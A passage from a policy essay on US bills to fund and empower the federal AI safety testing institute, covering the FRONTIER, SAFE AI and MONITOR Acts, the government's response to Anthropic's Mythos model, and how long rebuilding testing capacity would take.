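Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also wanted more but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Transformer's explanation is a House rule that stopped the committee from authorising more than $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. If the cap is low, extra money might pay for computers and contractors but not for the testers the institute needs most.

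The bill calls for a study of whether the institute should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security work. A 2025 Senate bill would have created a testing programme there and barred developers from selling an advanced system until it met the programme's criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

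The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would give the institute much more money, at $100 million a year, than the Institute for Progress's estimate for the full list of tasks. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft includes text from an earlier bipartisan bill that would have the commerce secretary appoint the institute's director. The draft would also let the institute pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

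The draft stalled because of a separate provision that would override many state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought this provision would make it do more harm than good. Supporters of a stronger institute therefore had to decide whether strengthening it was worth overriding state laws.

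Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their plan as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The July version does not mention the institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary who would run the system. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules while also finding staff, and the institute's testers would have been a natural place to start recruiting.

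The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess how it manages catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says these verifiers would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. These requirements are much stronger than a voluntary agreement, although reading a company's records is not the same as testing its model. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, a risk that the Audit Commission avoided by appointing each council's auditor itself. The bill's main safeguards are licensing and an annual GAO report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

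Supporters of private verification argue that the science of testing is too immature to leave to one government office. The Washington Examiner article says that nobody can yet tell when testers have done enough to call a system safe, and that a market for verifiers would attract the money and talent to find out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests instead that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of assessors that has to start from scratch. Both approaches need experts in government, either to run the tests or to recognise a bad verifier.

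The newest proposals are tougher on developers. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before release but leave the testing to private verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. The institute could also require human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models improve. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the latest three. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer overrides stronger state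 laws.

These proposals have little time left, because any bill that has not passed by January 2027 will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The response to Mythos

A government might rebuild much faster than these bills suggest if something frightened its leaders. Bullock told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and politicians suddenly want to expand the institute. The UK's experience in 2023 supports his view, since a worried prime minister had a working institute within about seven months. The response to Anthropic's Mythos model is a more recent test.

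Bullock describes a remarkable change in how administration officials talked about AI risks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Within about three months, a government that had played down those risks set up the NSA-led review, blocked two Anthropic models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It asked OpenAI to limit the GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners and had cleared the model for general release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

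The administration did not use those months to rebuild its testing capacity. The order gave the institute no new money, and in July the institute lost its director, Chris Fall. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and best-known technical expert, seems to have left at about the same time, when the alarm should have made his expertise most useful. This timing is inferred from the LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act, which mentions his "very recent" departure.

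Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the first discussions of how to respond to Mythos, none of them from the institute. The seven included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the Commerce official responsible for export controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. In June a bipartisan group of House members asked the Commerce Department what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to Rep. Liccardo's office.

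The institute's staff still had some effect. Without their tests, the government would have had to rely more on Anthropic or the NSA to learn what the models could do. The joint warning about Kimi K3 in July also needed an experienced team, not just alarm.

The response to the Mythos announcement shows that alarm can lead a government to restrict models and centralise decisions without hiring any testers. The House science committee voted to double the institute's funding less than three months after the announcement, but after eight months the vote had still not produced a law. One episode under one administration cannot show how every government would react, and a disaster with many victims might produce a stronger response than a model announcement.

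### What money and law could restore

If Congress approved $100 million for the institute, it could buy computing power and pay companies to build tests within a year. Replacing staff would take longer, even with higher salaries. At the hiring rates in the earlier example, an institute that had lost most of its experienced testers would need two to four years to replace them. It could recover sooner by recruiting from METR, the UK institute or the AI companies, but that would move expertise between organizations without adding to the total.

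A law could require companies to give the government the access to their models that they now give voluntarily. The SAFE AI Act would do this most directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, evaluators might not enter the companies until December 2028. In those 18 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold if METR's estimated rate of progress continued.

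Some delay may be unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a legal requirement to submit models is only as strong as the institute's capacity, because its staff would have to keep pace with every frontier release. Untrained evaluators might approve a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one. Congress could shorten the delay by funding recruitment before the requirement takes effect.

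The emergency powers would start much sooner under the SAFE AI Act, so the commerce secretary might have to judge a model before the new evaluators were ready. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how such a power could also restore some of the institute's standing. It would let the secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A longer order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the secretary would have to justify at a hearing if the developer challenged it. In June 2026 the administration could block Anthropic's models without publishing such a finding. Under the bill, a secretary who ignored the government's testers would risk losing the developer's challenge.

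Congress could protect existing test results by requiring the institute to preserve its unpublished reports and release them once they no longer help attackers, though any tests that were not run before a model was withdrawn are lost regardless.
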